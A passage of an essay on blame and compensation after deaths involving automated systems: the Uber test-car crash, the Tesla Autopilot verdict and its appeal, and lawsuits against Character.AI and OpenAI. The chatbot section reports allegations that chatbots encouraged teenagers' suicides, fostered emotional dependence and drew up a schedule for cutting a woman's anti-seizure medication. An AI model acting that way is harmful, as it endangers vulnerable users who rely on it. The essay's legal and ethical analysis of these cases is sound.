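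The idea fits the criminal case better than the public record. The NTSB criticised Vasquez, Uber and the state of Arizona, but only Vasquez faced charges. She deserved some blame, but Uber should have planned for lapses like hers. The board called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Punishing her alone shows Herzberg's family that someone did wrong, but it leaves out the people who decided that one operator, seldom supervised, was enough.

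### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury was less willing to put all the blame on the human. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

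In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee mainly responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Brett Schreiber, lead lawyer for the estate and Angulo, had argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

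Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, arguing that it "defies common sense" and that a carmaker should not be held responsible for a reckless driver, as Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports. In February 2026 Bloom refused, saying the evidence "more than" supported the verdict. Schreiber expressed relief that Tesla had finally faced consequences for its "misrepresentations of Autopilot's capabilities".

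Both statements are about Tesla. Bloom was assessing the evidence, as a judge must when a defendant challenges a verdict, and the lawyer was discussing the company's honesty. Neither explicitly said that Benavides mattered. Hershovitz would reply that the verdict itself conveyed this, because a jury that makes a company pay for misleading drivers treats the people those drivers might hit as having a right to better.

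Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and in July 2026 several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument conflates how much each party contributed to the crash with how bad its conduct was. A driver who takes his eyes off the road may contribute more to a particular crash than the company that sold him the car, but the company's conduct may still be worse if it misled thousands of drivers about when they could safely look away. The foundation also challenges the jury's finding more directly by denying that Tesla did anything reprehensible.

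According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorney general of Florida, where Benavides died, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that also filed a brief, objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. If Tesla wins on a ground like that, the finding against it will be overturned for reasons unrelated to how anyone regards Benavides. The Chamber's website listed the appeal as pending after the July briefs.

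### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots have so far led to settlements and new complaints. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and Garcia alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn.

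In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The two sides did not disclose the terms. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers announced that they would keep working together to promote young people's safety, ABC17 News reported. This promise may matter to the families, as it would have to many of Bismark's complainants in New Zealand, but it is not an admission that anyone wronged Setzer.

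*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The case appears not to have reached a verdict or settlement.

Many more families have sued OpenAI since then. One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by a couple whose daughter had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Its press release opens with a parent's complaint that they can no longer talk to their child because OpenAI is allowed to talk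 to children.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts are handling many of the group's earlier cases together. The attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI that month, after Florida had done so in June. They mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. If they win, a court will have found that OpenAI misled the public, which may help the families but would not be a finding that it wronged a particular child.

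None of these suits has yet led to a reported ruling that a chatbot company was at fault for a death. A company could argue, as Matthias might, that nobody there wrote or foresaw the words its chatbot produced. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that the company is still morally responsible when use of its chatbot leads to harm, even though it cannot perfectly control what the chatbot writes. They treat talking to a chatbot as a way of engaging with a fictional character and compare it with reading a novel or playing a video game. A novelist chooses every word but can't see that a reader is in distress or change the ending for him. A chatbot company has less control over the words, but it can monitor how people use the chatbot and keeps some control over it after release.

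This is a good answer to Matthias, who described manufacturers losing control of their machines once the machines began to learn in use. The comparison with fiction fits Setzer's case better than that of the woman with epilepsy, who allegedly wanted medical advice, not a story. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison, because a company can monitor and correct medical advice too.

The argument is less helpful in deciding how much blame a company deserves for a particular death. A company that noticed a child's distress and did nothing would be much more to blame than one that worked seriously on safeguards that still failed. Blame also depends on how closely a company ought to watch private conversations, since users have reason to object to constant surveillance. To judge a case, a court would need to know what the company saw and how it responded. Lawsuits can force companies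 to hand over this evidence, but a confidential settlement may keep it from the public.

### What the public learned about the dead

Much of what officials said about Herzberg was unflattering. The NTSB, which refers to her as "the pedestrian", found that she had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, and that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgment. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added that some people might call this victim-blaming, but that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. Lerner's theory suggests that these facts, though they belong in an investigation, would make it easier for people to see her death as her own doing. The criminal case did little to counter this, because Vasquez was convicted of putting someone in danger, not of killing Herzberg.

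A fund would have declared only that Herzberg died in a kind of crash it covered and that her family had a right to payment. The family would not have lost a public finding against Uber, because the settlement contained none. But their right to payment would have depended on the fund's design. Abraham and Rabin's fund would exclude both Uber's test car and the Tesla, because each needed a human ready to take over. If lawmakers extended the fund to such cars, its exception for pedestrians who step directly in front of a vehicle might have applied to Herzberg, and an official would then have told her family that her death did not really arise from the car's operation.

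A fund might have given Setzer's family a clearer answer than the settlement, which leaves open whether the chatbot contributed to his death. To pay them, the fund would have had to decide that it did, and could have published that decision. But the family would have had to let officials examine a troubled teenager's state of mind to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life. A decision about cause also would not have established that the company owed him more care. Families whose cases against OpenAI are still open may yet get a court ruling that the company owed more care.

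Benavides's family would have lost the most under a fund that ignored fault. A jury publicly found that Tesla shared responsibility with a careless driver for the death of a woman standing beside a parked car, and that Tesla's conduct deserved punishment. Such a fund could not have made either finding. The family waited more than six years for the verdict, and an appeal court may still overturn it. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026), and there would have been no verdict if it had accepted.
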